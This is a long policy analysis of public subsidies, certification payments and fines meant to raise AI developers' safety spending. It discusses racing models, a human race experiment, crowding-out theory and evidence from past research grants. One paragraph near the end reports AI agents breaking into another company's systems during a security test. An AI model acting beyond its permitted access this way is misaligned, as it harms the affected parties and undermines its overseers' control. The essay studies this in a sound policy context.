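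Whether subsidising the most cautious developer works depends on why that developer is cautious. If it believes that safety is hard to achieve while its rival believes that safety is trivially easy, subsidising the cautious developer is better, provided that only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. If the two differ only moderately, the same subsidy may improve safety more if it goes to the less cautious developer.

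If both companies agree on how hard safety is but one expects to lose more in a disaster, the government should, for many inputs to the model, subsidize the less worried one. Subsidizing the worried company prompts its rival to cut safety to catch up. If the rival gets the subsidy instead, it can relax a little, and the worried company won't sacrifice much safety to chase it. In *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors*, a post on the website quevivasbien, Jensen finds that this holds even in a case where the worried company is also better at safety work, and acknowledges that the result is counterintuitive.

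Jensen suspects that it comes from assuming that any developer can cause a disaster, even one that is losing. In the 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues, only the leader can cause one, so a company that cannot win gives up and does no damage. AI seems to fall between these two assumptions. A company a year behind the leader may never build the most dangerous system of its day, but it can still release a system that helps criminals.

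### Payments with conditions

All these subsidies pay for computing power that developers can use as they like. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, also on quevivasbien, Jensen concludes that such price changes aren't an especially promising way to improve safety and that conditional payments are probably much better.

A follow-up by Jensen, Trager and Emery-Xu compares three such policies. The first is a subsidy that developers can use only for safety research. The second is a certification-contingent subsidy, which here discounts everything a developer buys, based on an audit of its spending plans. The third is a penalty for developers that fail such an audit. According to Jensen's summary, *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, all three generally do better than an unrestricted subsidy for computing power. The certification-contingent subsidy and the penalty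 can be significantly more effective than the safety-only subsidy, in both cost and the amount of safety produced.

The example with θ = 1.5 shows why. In the table, a certified developer must keep its own risk at or below 2.5%. It receives a fixed payment instead of a discount, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

| Policy, applied to both developers | Computing power for performance | Total risk | Public cost per developer, as a share of the prize |
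|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.8% | – |
| Half price for all computing power | +85% | 10.5% | 9% |
| Half price for safety only | +14% | 8.3% | 3% |
| Payment for certified developers | −46% | 4.9% | 3% |
| Equal penalty for uncertified developers | −46% | 4.9% | 0% if both comply |

The safety-only subsidy makes each developer use about 70% more computing power for safety. But adding performance is less risky for a safer developer, so both race somewhat harder and lose part of the safety gain. If they had kept performance constant, the total risk would have fallen to 7.6% instead of 8.3%.

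A certificate stops them from doing this. A developer that wants a more capable system has to buy enough extra safety to stay below 2.5%, which makes performance more expensive and slows the race. For roughly the same public money, the certification payment reduces the risk more than three times as much as the safety-only subsidy.

The developers may even welcome the penalty. Without any policy, each can expect to gain 0.26 of the prize after costs. If both meet the standard, each can expect 0.34, even without a payment. They don't do so voluntarily because a developer that ignored the standard while its rival met it could expect 0.36. A penalty worth about 3% of the prize removes that incentive. Jensen's summary includes the same argument, that companies caught in a prisoner's dilemma might prefer severe penalties if that is needed to restrain their competitors.

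Certification would work less well today than in this example, which assumes that an auditor can tell a 2.5% chance of disaster from a 5% chance. No auditor can currently do that for advanced AI.

### The number of developers

The effect of more resources may also depend on how many companies are racing. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms trying to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed and the risk of catastrophe from AGI rises.

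Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but whether it raises or lowers that risk depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical number. Below this number, reaching AGI has a positive expected value for the firms. Above it, the expected value is negative, but they race anyway. Dziuda explains in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

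When few firms compete, extra resources can make AGI safer because the firms put enough of them into safety. If many firms are competing, however, a subsidy they can spend on anything makes AGI more dangerous. Dziuda therefore suggests both limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. Subsidising new entrants to increase competition would go against this suggestion.

These results complement the threshold θ = α/β, which depends on technology, not on the number of firms. The findings differ partly because Jensen's developers can buy as much computing power as they want at the going price, while the firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model must take resources from safety to gain speed. Their model fits a period when chips are scarce, and Jensen's fits one when developers can easily raise money and buy more. A cash subsidy would do little if no more chips were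 available.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious public developer can help in some circumstances, even though it adds a competitor. UChicago Harris reports that a government project that put safety before speed could lead private companies to be more careful too, because they would feel less pressure from it than from an ordinary rival. Similarly, in Jensen's model, when one developer becomes more worried about disaster, the other also becomes a little safer, because it can spend less on competing. The public project would have this effect only if it stayed cautious even when it fell behind, which would be politically difficult after a government had spent billions on it.

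### A minimum share for safety

A government could go further than a subsidy and require every developer to devote a set share of its computing power to safety. Gan examines this in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, each of three companies devotes a fixed share of its computing power to safety and chooses how to divide the rest between capability research and serving customers. The race begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any of the companies destroys the expected profits of all three.

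At the start, each company uses 5% of its computing power for safety and 50% for capability research. The race lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. When Gan raises the safety share to 25% for everyone, the risk falls only to 53.6%. Anthropic, which considers itself careful, measured its own safety share at about 6% in July 2026, so a 25% requirement would roughly quadruple it.

This is partly because the companies speed up. Safety research makes moving fast less dangerous, so they raise their capability research from 50% to 75% of computing power, which is all that safety research leaves. Gan gets a similar response by making safety research more productive, as successful public grants might do. If safety knowledge grows 25% faster and the companies keep their original pace, the risk falls to 63%. When they are free to respond, they increase capability research to 61% of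 computing power and the risk falls only to 66%, so their response cancels about a quarter of the improvement.

To explain why they race so hard, Gan calculates how much danger a month's delay would have to remove before a company accepted it. With N companies, a monthly discount rate r, a prize that makes up a share π of the industry's value, and a number κ for how much a head start improves the odds of winning, the answer is

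N · r + κ · (N − 1) · π

With three companies, a discount rate of 0.25%, π = 0.5 and κ = 0.075, this comes to about 8.3% a month. If the companies followed a common rule that maximised their joint profits, they would accept a month's delay for only 0.25%. They would cut capability research almost to nothing, take 69 months and face a risk of 6%. The contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 of the 8.3 percentage points, and a safety subsidy does not affect it.

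Policies that reduce the advantage of a head start lower the risk more in this model. If a head start counted for half as much, the companies would use only 8% of their computing power for capability research and the risk would fall to 49%, lower than with the 25% safety share. If every company published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan acknowledges that real companies would publish late, keep some work private and worry about foreign rivals. The proposed American tax credit would require companies to publish their safety findings but not their capability findings, so it wouldn't slow them in this way.

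One company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three slows to the pace of the common rule, the others reduce capability research from 50% to 35% and the risk falls to 57%. That fall is about 27% of the improvement the rule would bring. Subsidising one especially careful company to go slowly would be limited in the same way.

These percentages depend heavily on assumptions. Gan takes the 75% risk and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, then chooses κ so that the companies devote 50% of their computing power to capability research. The speed of the race is therefore an assumption, and the model is not evidence that companies really race this fast. In surveys, AI researchers' median estimates of the risk of catastrophe are much lower, at 5% to 10%. When the model starts from a 25% risk, a month's delay has to remove 1.7% of danger instead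 of 8.3%, and the common rule lowers the risk to 4%. The race is still too fast, but the contest for the prize matters less.

### The White House Accord

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. Each company agreed to set up internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and a team to check those controls. Each also agreed to have an outside auditor or evaluator and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary and contains no penalties.

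Gan argues that the accord won't slow the race, because it doesn't limit capability research and each company still gains just as much from arriving early. At best, the audits will lead the companies to do more or better safety work, with the partial benefits described above. Making the accord compulsory would require the companies to undergo the audits, but each could still choose its own speed.

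This conclusion follows almost directly from how the model represents an audit. If a bad result made a board postpone a release, the audit would affect speed as well as safety effort, and the accord could achieve more than Gan's figures suggest. But the accord doesn't require the companies to publish the results, so an outsider would have trouble telling whether an audit had delayed a release. In the terms of Jensen's follow-up, the accord has an auditor but no payment or penalty that depends on the findings.

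### When competition helps

Competition can also lead businesses to invest more in safety, as it does in Tsoy's model of a company that supplies a language model to competing businesses. The errors in question are ordinary ones, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice. The agency bears the cost of its own errors, so making fewer of them lets it undercut its rivals. In the model, safety training also doesn't make the product less useful. In Jensen's model, by contrast, safety uses up resources that the developer could have spent on winning.

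A subsidy for reducing everyday errors would therefore be fairly safe, but it is less necessary than one for reducing dangers that fall mostly on outsiders. The racing models apply to those dangers, and a badly designed subsidy there can backfire.

Companies may also wait too long. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that a firm may delay its product to learn from its rivals' mistakes. A first-mover advantage encourages earlier release, and premature release is more likely when firms' technologies are more similar. Since the leading AI developers use similar methods and release new models every few months, rushing currently looks like the more serious problem.

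Even rapid progress in outside safety research may not end a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while the safe level of capability rises at a steady rate, for example because alignment research advances. When the firms are tied, both pause if they are slightly beyond the safe level but race if they are far beyond it. In one version of the model, they could still keep racing even when the safe level rises almost as fast as the firms can develop. Grants for safety research would work better in this model if they came before the firms had moved far beyond the safe level.

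### People in a race

These models assume that companies respond to their rivals in a calculated way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people respond. They recruited participants online, put them in pairs and asked each to run a company developing a technology. The main analysis covers 338 people.

In every round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5. An unsafe choice also earned more points immediately: 2.4 rather than 1 against a safe opponent, and 2 rather than 0.6 against an unsafe one. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so races averaged nine rounds. The player in front at the end won 100 points, or each got 50 if they tied.

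A player who won or tied could then lose everything in a setback. For a player who had chosen unsafe development in every round, the chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player who had chosen it in half the rounds faced half that risk.

Under these rules, a player's points depend heavily on what the opponent does. The table gives the expected points for a player who makes the same choice throughout an average race.

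| Choice | Opponent always safe | Opponent always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 59 | 5 |
| Always unsafe, maximum risk 10% | 109 | 61 |
| Always unsafe, maximum risk 60% | 49 | 27 |
| Always unsafe, maximum risk 90% | 12 | 7 |

When the maximum risk is 60% or 90%, a player does better by matching the opponent's choice of safe or unsafe development. Unsafe development is the better choice only at 10%, whatever the opponent does.

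Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted in advance that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that cautious people would choose unsafe development less often. The data supported neither prediction. Participants in every group often chose unsafe development, and those in the 60% and 90% groups did so about equally often. (The researchers added the 10% group later.)

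The state of the race did predict unsafe choices. When a player was level with the opponent and had just made a safe choice, the odds that the player would be unsafe in the next round were about 80% to 90% higher if the opponent had just been unsafe than if the opponent had been safe. After a round in which both had been safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about a quarter lower for each step the player was ahead, but this result was barely statistically significant and disappeared in an analysis that left out players' first choices.

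This fits the worry that a modest subsidy to one developer will make its rival cut corners to catch up. It also suggests that a reward or penalty would work better if each company could see that its competitors were complying. But the researchers found these patterns only after their predictions had failed, so another experiment would have to confirm them. Every participant faced a rival under the same rules, so the experiment can't show how people would behave with less competition. A setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas the greatest dangers of AI fall on everyone.

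The experiment also did not include a subsidy. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira, Lenaerts and Santos, 2020) uses an evolutionary model, which suggests that rewarding safe developers may speed them up while keeping them safe. This prediction would be worth testing on people in the same way.

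## Can public money crowd out private safety effort?

Public money can fail to buy any extra safety even when developers aren't racing, because a developer may cut its own safety spending when someone else is paying. Economists call this crowding out. The opposite, crowding in, happens when public spending leads a company to spend more of its own money.

Public money could displace private safety work in four ways. The government may pay for research that a developer would have done itself. A developer that receives a grant may move its own safety money to other uses. Public projects may compete for a small pool of safety researchers and drive up their pay. And a company that took care out of conviction, or to protect its reputation, may take less care once the government pays it to be careful.

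### Research the developer would have done anyway

The developer in the worked example spends $161 million on safety and leaves a 2% risk of an accident. Suppose a public institute does $100 million worth of the same work and gives the results away. If G is the value of the public research, the developer now minimises

s + p₀ · L · e^(−(s + G)/k)

The company still wants total safety spending, s + G, to equal $161 million, so it cuts its own spending to $61 million. The risk stays at 2%, and the $100 million of public money only makes the company richer by that amount.

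The institute makes no difference to safety until it does more than $161 million of work, because up to that point the developer cuts its own safety work by the same amount. With $200 million of public research, the risk falls to about 1.4%, but total safety work rises by only $39 million. To reach $391 million, the best level for society, the government would have to pay for all of it.

This kind of crowding out isn't always wasteful. If four developers would each have done the same $100 million of work, one public project saves them $400 million in total. Crowding out also can't happen at a developer that was spending nothing. In the example, a company that would lose less than $1 billion in an accident does no safety work and leaves a 10% risk. If it adopts the institute's $100 million of research, its risk falls to 3.7%. Free research may therefore reduce risk most at the least careful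 developers, provided they use it.

### The neutrality theorem

Economists have made this argument more generally about voluntary gifts to a public good, which benefits people whether or not they paid for it. Warr published the first version in 1983, and Bergstrom, Blume and Varian extended it in *On the private provision of public goods* (1986). Faias, Moreno-García and Myles restate and prove the theorem in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* (2019).

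Suppose several people give to the same cause, and each decides how much to give while taking the others' gifts as fixed. If the government moves income from some givers to others, and takes less from each than he was giving, neither the total given nor the amount each giver keeps for himself changes. The same reasoning applies if the government taxes the givers and spends the money on the cause.

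For example, three AI companies give $40 million, $30 million and $20 million to a shared library of safety tests. The government taxes each of them $10 million and puts the $30 million into the library. The companies then cut their contributions to $30 million, $20 million and $10 million, so the library still gets $90 million.

The proof depends on a giver's budget, which is his own income plus whatever others provide of the public good, because he consumes that good too. After the tax, each company has $10 million less income. The government provides $30 million and the other two companies together withdraw $20 million, so others provide $10 million more than before. Each company's budget is therefore unchanged, and it chooses the same total amount of the public good.

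The lecture notes *Public Goods Voluntary Provision* (2017) show that even a subsidy for giving can leave total funding for a public good unchanged. Suppose the government refunds a quarter of every gift out of money it would otherwise have spent on the cause. A giver who adds a dollar gets 25 cents back, but the government has 25 cents less to spend. The giver has paid 75 cents to add 75 cents to the public good, which he could have done without the subsidy.

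The theorem holds only under strict conditions. The tax must fall only on people who give, and it mustn't stop any of them from giving. A $25 million tax on each company would break the second condition, because the smallest giver gives only $20 million. Givers must also care only about the total given. If they enjoy giving for its own sake, or benefit more from their own contribution than from other people's, they won't cut their gifts by the full amount of the tax. *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* adds that neutrality fails when givers consider how they affect prices. Barbieri and Malueg find that when givers don't know one another's costs or preferences, crowding out can be less than, equal to or more than one for one.

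AI companies don't fit these conditions well. General taxpayers fund safety grants, so under the theorem the companies would gain and spend part of that gain on safety. But the developer in the worked example doesn't buy more safety when it gets richer. It stops spending when another dollar of safety work would save it less than a dollar, so public research that duplicates its work fully displaces its own spending, no matter who pays the tax.

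Public research rarely duplicates a company's work exactly, which is a better reason to expect less than full crowding out. A university can publish a method for detecting deception in a model, but it can't guard the company's servers or decide whether to delay a release.

### When research makes safety cheaper

Public research can also lower k by making the developer's own safety work cheaper, as in the earlier example of a 10% saving. If researchers halve k from $100 million to $50 million, the developer's best level of spending falls by $46 million, to $50 million × ln 10, or about $115 million. The remaining risk still falls from 2% to 1%, which reduces society's expected harm by $500 million.

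With different starting points, the developer spends more on safety when it becomes cheaper. The starting risk in the table is 10% unless the research changes it.

| Developer's own loss in an accident | Effect of the public research | Private safety spending | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5bn | Replaces $100m of the developer's work | $161m → $61m | 2% → 2% |
| $5bn | Halves the starting risk to 5% | $161m → $92m | 2% → 2% |
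| $5bn | Halves k from $100m to $50m | $161m → $115m | 2% → 1% |
| $2bn | Cuts k from $150m to $100m | $43m → $69m | 7.5% → 5% |
| $900m | Halves k from $100m to $50m | $0 → $29m | 10% → 5.6% |

When safety gets cheaper, the developer needs less money to maintain its existing protection, but more protection becomes worth buying. In this model, spending rises if the developer has removed less than 63% of the starting risk (1 − 1/e), and falls if it has removed more. The developer with $5 billion at stake has removed 80% of the risk, so it spends less, while the one with $2 billion at stake has removed only 25% and spends more. A fall in private spending is therefore weak evidence that a programme has failed. In a race, some of the safety gain would be lost because greater safety lets developers go faster at a risk they accept.

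In the second row, researchers find a way of training models that halves the risk before the developer does any safety work of its own. The developer then cuts its safety spending by $69 million, and the final risk stays at 2%. For a careful developer, public research lowers the final risk only if it makes further risk reduction cheaper. Funders may find it hard to tell in advance which kind of research they are paying for.

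### Money that the developer can move

Earmarking money given to the developer itself does little to prevent crowding out, because the company can cut its own contribution, as in the earlier example of a $50 million grant. An official can check that the funded project took place, but not which other project the company would have paid for without the grant.

Governments sometimes require companies to match their grants. David, Hall and Toole (1999), in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?*, describe a study by Klette and Moen of Norwegian high-technology firms between 1982 and 1995. Firms had to pay half the cost of each funded project, and they took that half from their normal research budgets. They neither cut nor increased their own research spending. Over a longer period, though, the grants seemed to raise research spending permanently.

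The way officials choose projects can make the problem worse. Wallsten, in *The R&D Boondoggle*, points out that the US Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR) told its managers to select proposals for technical merit and commercial potential, the criteria a private investor would use. Managers look good when their projects succeed, even if the projects would have succeeded without public money. When the Defense Department funded projects that sold less well, government auditors asked whether it should put more emphasis on commercial success. Managers of an AI safety fund would face the same temptation if they judged the fund by how quickly developers adopted its results, because the quickest way to get a method adopted is to fund one that developers were about to invent.

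### Bidding for the same researchers

Public money can also reduce safety work at a company that receives none of it, by raising the pay of the researchers it needs. Goolsbee (1998) notes in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* that most research spending is pay. The number of qualified scientists responds slowly to higher pay, so much of any increase in public funding goes into salaries. Using US wage data, he found that government research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Civil and chemical engineers, whose work had little to do with defence, got no such rise, according to *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*. Goolsbee calculates that studies that ignore the higher wages may overstate the effectiveness of research policy by 30% to 50%.

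Suppose there are 1,000 AI safety researchers, each paid $500,000 a year by private employers, and the government offers another $100 million a year. If nobody else can do the work, average pay rises to $600,000 and the extra money buys no extra research. If instead each 1% rise in pay attracts 1% more researchers, pay and numbers both rise by about 9.5%. The public projects then employ about 180 people, nearly half of whom came from private teams.

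Wage increases can also make crowding out look like crowding in. If higher pay made safety work 10% more expensive for the developer in the example, its safety spending would rise from $161 million to $167 million, but that would buy only as much safety work as $151 million did before. The remaining risk would rise from 2% to 2.2%.

The risk of crowding out depends on whether a programme brings new people into the field. Britain's Alignment Project recruits from several fields besides computer science and had far more applicants than grants. That suggests a supply of researchers who lack funding, although it doesn't show how many of the applicants could do good work. Programmes that train researchers also raise the supply over time. The effect on wages is strongest in the first few years, which is a drawback for governments that want quick results.

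### Paying people for what they did willingly

Some developers may spend on safety for reasons unrelated to expected losses. Founders may believe in it, staff may refuse to work for a careless company, and a company may want a reputation for caring more than its rivals. A subsidy can weaken each of these motives. If the government pays every developer to run a safety team, having one no longer shows that a company is unusually careful, and employees may start to see the work as a service to the government.

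Suppose a developer's pride in its work makes each dollar of safety spending feel like 80 cents, so it spends $183 million instead of $161 million. If a 10% tax credit destroyed that pride, each dollar would cost 90 cents and spending would fall to $171 million. A 25% credit would raise spending to $190 million even if it also destroyed the pride, but most of the subsidy would replace the lost motive. If the pride survived, the 25% credit would raise spending to $221 million.

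The enjoyment of giving that makes this loss possible also weakens the neutrality theorem, since people who like to contribute don't stop when the government contributes too. It is unknown whether payment would weaken developers' motives. The grant studies below measure total research spending or later investment, so they can't separate a change in motives from other causes. A grant to a university avoids paying developers for what they would do out of conscience.

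### Evidence from other research grants

David and colleagues reviewed 33 sets of results on whether public research spending replaces private spending. Eleven found that it did overall, including 9 of the 19 from studies of firms or their divisions but only 2 of the 14 from studies of whole industries or countries.

The contrast doesn't prove that the benefits spread between firms. A scientific advance can attract both public and private money to an industry, so the two rise together even if neither causes the other. Higher wages also inflate private spending in the aggregate figures. David and colleagues therefore draw no general conclusion, and a simple count of studies with such different methods wouldn't support one.

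A comparison of firms can be just as misleading if strong research companies win more grants. Wallsten addressed this problem in a study of the SBIR program, which requires federal agencies with large research budgets to reserve part of them for small firms. He collected data on firms that won grants between 1990 and 1992, firms that applied and lost, and eligible firms that never applied. To separate the effect of a grant from the quality of the firm, he used the size of the budget from which each firm could have won an award. A larger budget leads to more awards, but its size doesn't depend on how good a particular firm is.

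*The Effects of Government-Industry R&D Programs on Private R&D* (Wallsten, 2000) found that government research grants displaced firms' own research spending dollar for dollar and had no effect on employment. Each award was worth about $500,000, and firms cut their own research spending by about $530,000 per award. This estimate comes from only 81 firms, because only companies listed on a stock exchange had to disclose their research spending. The reported statistics are compatible with a cut of anywhere from under $100,000 to almost $1 million per award.

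In *Financing Innovation*, Howell (2017) studied the same programme at the Department of Energy and found a more favourable result. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition and funded those above a cut-off. Firms that narrowly won should be similar to firms that narrowly lost, so Howell could treat differences in their later outcomes as an effect of the grant. Howell's 2019 report for the department describes data on applications from 1995 to 2013.

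An early-stage award, usually about $150,000, roughly doubled a firm's chance of later receiving venture capital, from 10% to 19% in a 2014 draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*. The awards also led to more patents and higher revenue. However, the larger grants of about $1 million that followed had no measurable effect except a small increase in patents, as Howell explains in NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*. Almost 40% of the early-stage winners never applied for a larger grant, and these firms were disproportionately those that had already found investors.

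The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Wallsten studied later-stage awards, where Howell also found little benefit, and his companies were listed, so they could raise money from shareholders. The studies also measured different outcomes, research spending in Wallsten's case and new venture capital in Howell's. Studies with better methods still disagree, though. The slides *The causal effects of R&D grants* contrast Howell's results with a 2014 study by Bronzini and Iachini, which also compared firms on either side of a cut-off, in one limited region, and found no effect.

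The best evidence for crowding in comes from defence. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, compared industries across OECD countries and followed individual French firms. Governments might send research money to industries that are already booming, which would make the money look more effective than it is. The study therefore used predicted changes in defence research, which depend more on military needs than on an industry's commercial prospects. In their 2019 working paper, a 10% increase in government-financed research led to a 5% to 6% increase in privately financed research.

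The effect in dollars depends on how much each side already spends. If the government pays for $100 million of an industry's research and companies pay for $500 million, another $10 million of public money would bring in $25 million to $30 million of private money. If companies spent only $100 million, the same $10 million would bring in $5 million to $6 million.

Some of this response may come from firms hoping for military orders. David and colleagues describe a study of 187 American firms in which Lichtenberg found that research contracts no longer had a significant effect on private research once he accounted for the government's purchases from each firm. If firms mainly invest to win sales, a grant for AI safety that leads to no sales will bring in less private money than defence research did. The government might do better to combine the grant with a purchase condition.

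Even when public money crowds in private research, the effect can take years. Toole's study of American drug companies, also in the review, matched public and private research in seven fields of medicine. A 10% increase in the stock of public basic research led to about 5% more private research, but only after six to eight years. With a similar lag, any increase in private safety research would come long after many of today's AI models are obsolete.

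Ending a programme may also reduce private spending by more than starting it raised it. Mansfield and Switzer interviewed research executives at 25 firms about energy technology. An extra dollar of federal money led the firms to spend six cents more of their own over two years, while a one-dollar cut led them to spend 44 cents less over three years. One-off safety funds such as the Alignment Project could have the same effect when they end.

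### Who is short of money

The results for small firms are favourable because a company that can't pay for its promising projects will use a grant to start one. A company that can already finance every project it wants has no reason to add another, since the grant doesn't make the next project more profitable.

David and colleagues distinguish three cases. If a firm can't raise any more money, it adds the whole grant to its research spending. If it can borrow more only at rising interest rates, it adds part of the grant. If it can raise as much as it likes at a constant cost, it adds nothing, unless investors take the grant as a good sign and offer the firm cheaper capital.

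The developer in the worked example wants to spend $161 million. If it could raise only $100 million, the remaining risk would be 3.7%. A $50 million grant would then go entirely to new safety work and lower the risk to 2.2%.

OpenAI and Anthropic are much closer to the company that can finance everything. Investors have been willing to cover their operating losses, and neither would cancel a safety project it valued because it lacked a few million dollars. In later work, Howell similarly reports that awards seem to crowd out private investment among larger firms that win many of them. But even these firms are tiny compared with a leading AI developer, so applying the result to AI takes some extrapolation.

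A firm's size is an imperfect guide to whether it needs public money. The oldest study in the review, Blank and Stigler (1957), found that public contracts were associated with less private research across manufacturing as a whole but with more of it at firms with over 5,000 employees. Large firms may be better at using what they learn from public projects. A safety team can also be short of resources at a rich company. OpenAI's Superalignment team repeatedly asked for chips and didn't get them, although the company had plenty. A grant paid to the company would have gone to the same managers who refused those requests.

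Universities, nonprofits and small companies that test models look more like Howell's young firms, and a grant from the Alignment Project is a large sum for them. Howell's work with colleagues on the US Air Force suggests that governments could reach them through open calls for proposals. When the Air Force let firms propose any technology it might need, it attracted more start-ups without previous defence contracts, and winning an award raised a firm's chances of selling to the military and finding investors. Awards for narrowly specified technologies had no measurable effect.

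### Work a developer would soon do anyway

Charitable donors face the same problem, according to people who advise them on AI safety. They argue that commercial pressure gives each developer a reason to do some safety work, and that the developer does less if a charity pays for the same kind of work. A charity also achieves very little by funding work that a company would have produced within a couple of months. The advisers therefore recommend funding work that no company has a reason to do, such as ambitious approaches to alignment, ways to verify a treaty on AI, and political advocacy.

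If a grant only speeds up work the developer would have done anyway, its value depends on the size of the risk and the length of the delay it avoids. Suppose the 2% risk in the example applies to one year, and a new method cuts it by a tenth. Having the method six months early prevents 0.1 percentage points of risk, which is worth $50 million to society if an accident would do $50 billion of harm. Having it two months early would still be worth about $17 million. Either benefit could easily justify a grant of a million dollars.

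Ownership of the results also matters. Howell and colleagues studied researchers at 22 universities who lost federal funding and turned partly to private funders. These researchers published less, especially basic research, and were about half as likely to found a high-technology start-up. They also became twice as likely to be named as inventors on patents, apparently because companies kept more control over the work they paid for. If public money replaces a company's own spending on AI safety, it might similarly let every developer use methods that would otherwise have stayed private.

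If outside researchers prevent small, visible failures, they may also remove the pressure to prevent large ones. Companies and governments become more careful after an AI system does something alarming. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. Commercial interest in safety appears to have risen since, and the new monitoring that OpenAI described in August is consistent with this.

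In the model, this happens when a developer misjudges its starting risk. Suppose publicly funded outside work prevents so many minor failures that the developer believes the risk of a serious accident is 5% when it is still 10%. The developer then cuts its safety spending from $161 million to $92 million, and the true remaining risk doubles from 2% to 4%.

The argument has limits. Many warning incidents hurt people, and a government may respond badly or not at all. The argument also assumes that people can contain the failure, and its proponents accept that it no longer applies once AI systems are strong enough to escape human control. But it is still a reason to favour public research that makes danger easier to see, such as testing, because this can crowd in private effort. If an institute's tests show the overconfident developer that its true starting risk is 10%, the developer raises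 its spending from $92 million back to $161 million.

Another objection is that careful developers will adopt new safety methods and slow down, while reckless ones ignore them and pull ahead. This applies to methods that add steps before a release, but much less to research that makes an existing step quicker or cheaper, because using the improved step doesn't delay a developer.

### Finding out for AI

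No published study appears to measure whether public or charitable money has displaced AI developers' own safety spending. Such a study would need the developers to release several years of spending figures, broken down by subject and counted the same way throughout. Anthropic's data from July 2026 cover a single week, so they can't show a change over time.

With better figures, researchers could use Toole's method to divide safety work into fields, such as detecting deception or preventing theft, and check whether developers spent less in the fields that received public grants than in the others. They would also need data on researchers' pay to tell whether higher spending reflected more work or higher pay. Counting published papers would be easier, but a company may stop publishing in a field without stopping its research.

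Funders could find out sooner whether the people they support needed the money. Wallsten warns against asking them directly, since a firm that hopes for another grant won't say no. He recommends the economist Adam Jaffe's idea of funding some proposals at random, or at least publishing the names of applicants who narrowly missed out. If most of those applicants go ahead with their projects using other money, the winners probably would have done so too.

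The Alignment Project has hundreds of unsuccessful applicants, so it could try this comparison now. If it compared its 60 funded projects with the 60 that came closest to being funded, it could reliably detect a difference of about 25 percentage points in the share of projects that went ahead. That would be enough to distinguish a programme that funds mostly new work from one that funds almost no new work, but it would miss smaller differences. The comparison also wouldn't show whether developers had cut back their own safety effort, because most of the applicants don't work for them.

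## When do penalties work better than rewards?

When a government uses penalties instead of rewards, it doesn't risk paying developers for safety work they would have done anyway. In the earlier example of a race between two developers, the threat of a fine reduced the risk as much as a certification payment did, at no public cost. But that example assumed that an auditor catches every violation and that the company can afford the fine. A penalty is much weaker if either assumption is false.

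### How large a fine has to be

For the developer in the worked example, raising safety spending from $161 million to $391 million, the best level for society, costs $140 million on balance. If an auditor catches a developer that falls short with probability q, the developer complies only if

q × fine ≥ $140 million

With a 20% chance of getting caught, the fine has to be at least $700 million. Weaker requirements need much smaller fines.

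| Required safety spending | Smallest fine, certain detection | 50% detection | 20% detection | 5% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $211m | $11m | $21m | $53m | $213m |
| $261m | $37m | $74m | $184m | $736m |
| $311m | $72m | $145m | $362m | $1,446m |
| $391m | $140m | $280m | $700m | $2,800m |

A purchase condition enforced with the same audits works only if the contract earns the developer these same amounts in profit. The government has to buy AI services to provide that profit, whereas nobody pays a fine if the threat of it is enough to make developers comply. A developer can turn down a contract, but it can escape a fine only by leaving the market. It will leave if its sales there earn less than it would spend on compliance, so a small country can't enforce an expensive requirement with fines, however large they are.

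A fixed fine that is slightly too small achieves nothing. Suppose officials set the fine at $700 million because they expect to catch 20% of violations, but the developer knows they catch only 10%. The expected fine is then $70 million, half the $140 million cost of complying, so the developer keeps spending $161 million.

A fine that grows with the shortfall is less sensitive to errors in the estimated detection rate. Suppose the government charges $4.50 for every dollar by which a developer falls short of $391 million, and catches 20% of violations. Each missing dollar then costs the developer 90 cents in fines on average, plus at least 10 cents in expected accident costs, so it spends the full $391 million. If the true detection rate is 10%, the developer still raises its spending from $161 million to $221 million. At the margin, such a fine works like a tax credit, without the public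 cost. But the auditor has to measure how far the developer fell short, which is harder than checking whether it passed.

Raising the fine doesn't always make up for weak audits, because the developer holds most of the evidence and a larger fine gives it more reason to hide that evidence. If doubling the fine to $1.4 billion led developers to hide enough evidence to cut the detection rate from 20% to 8%, the expected fine would drop from $140 million to $112 million and compliance would stop. A reward encourages disclosure, because a developer that wants the payment has to show the auditor what it did.

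### Fines under the EU AI Act

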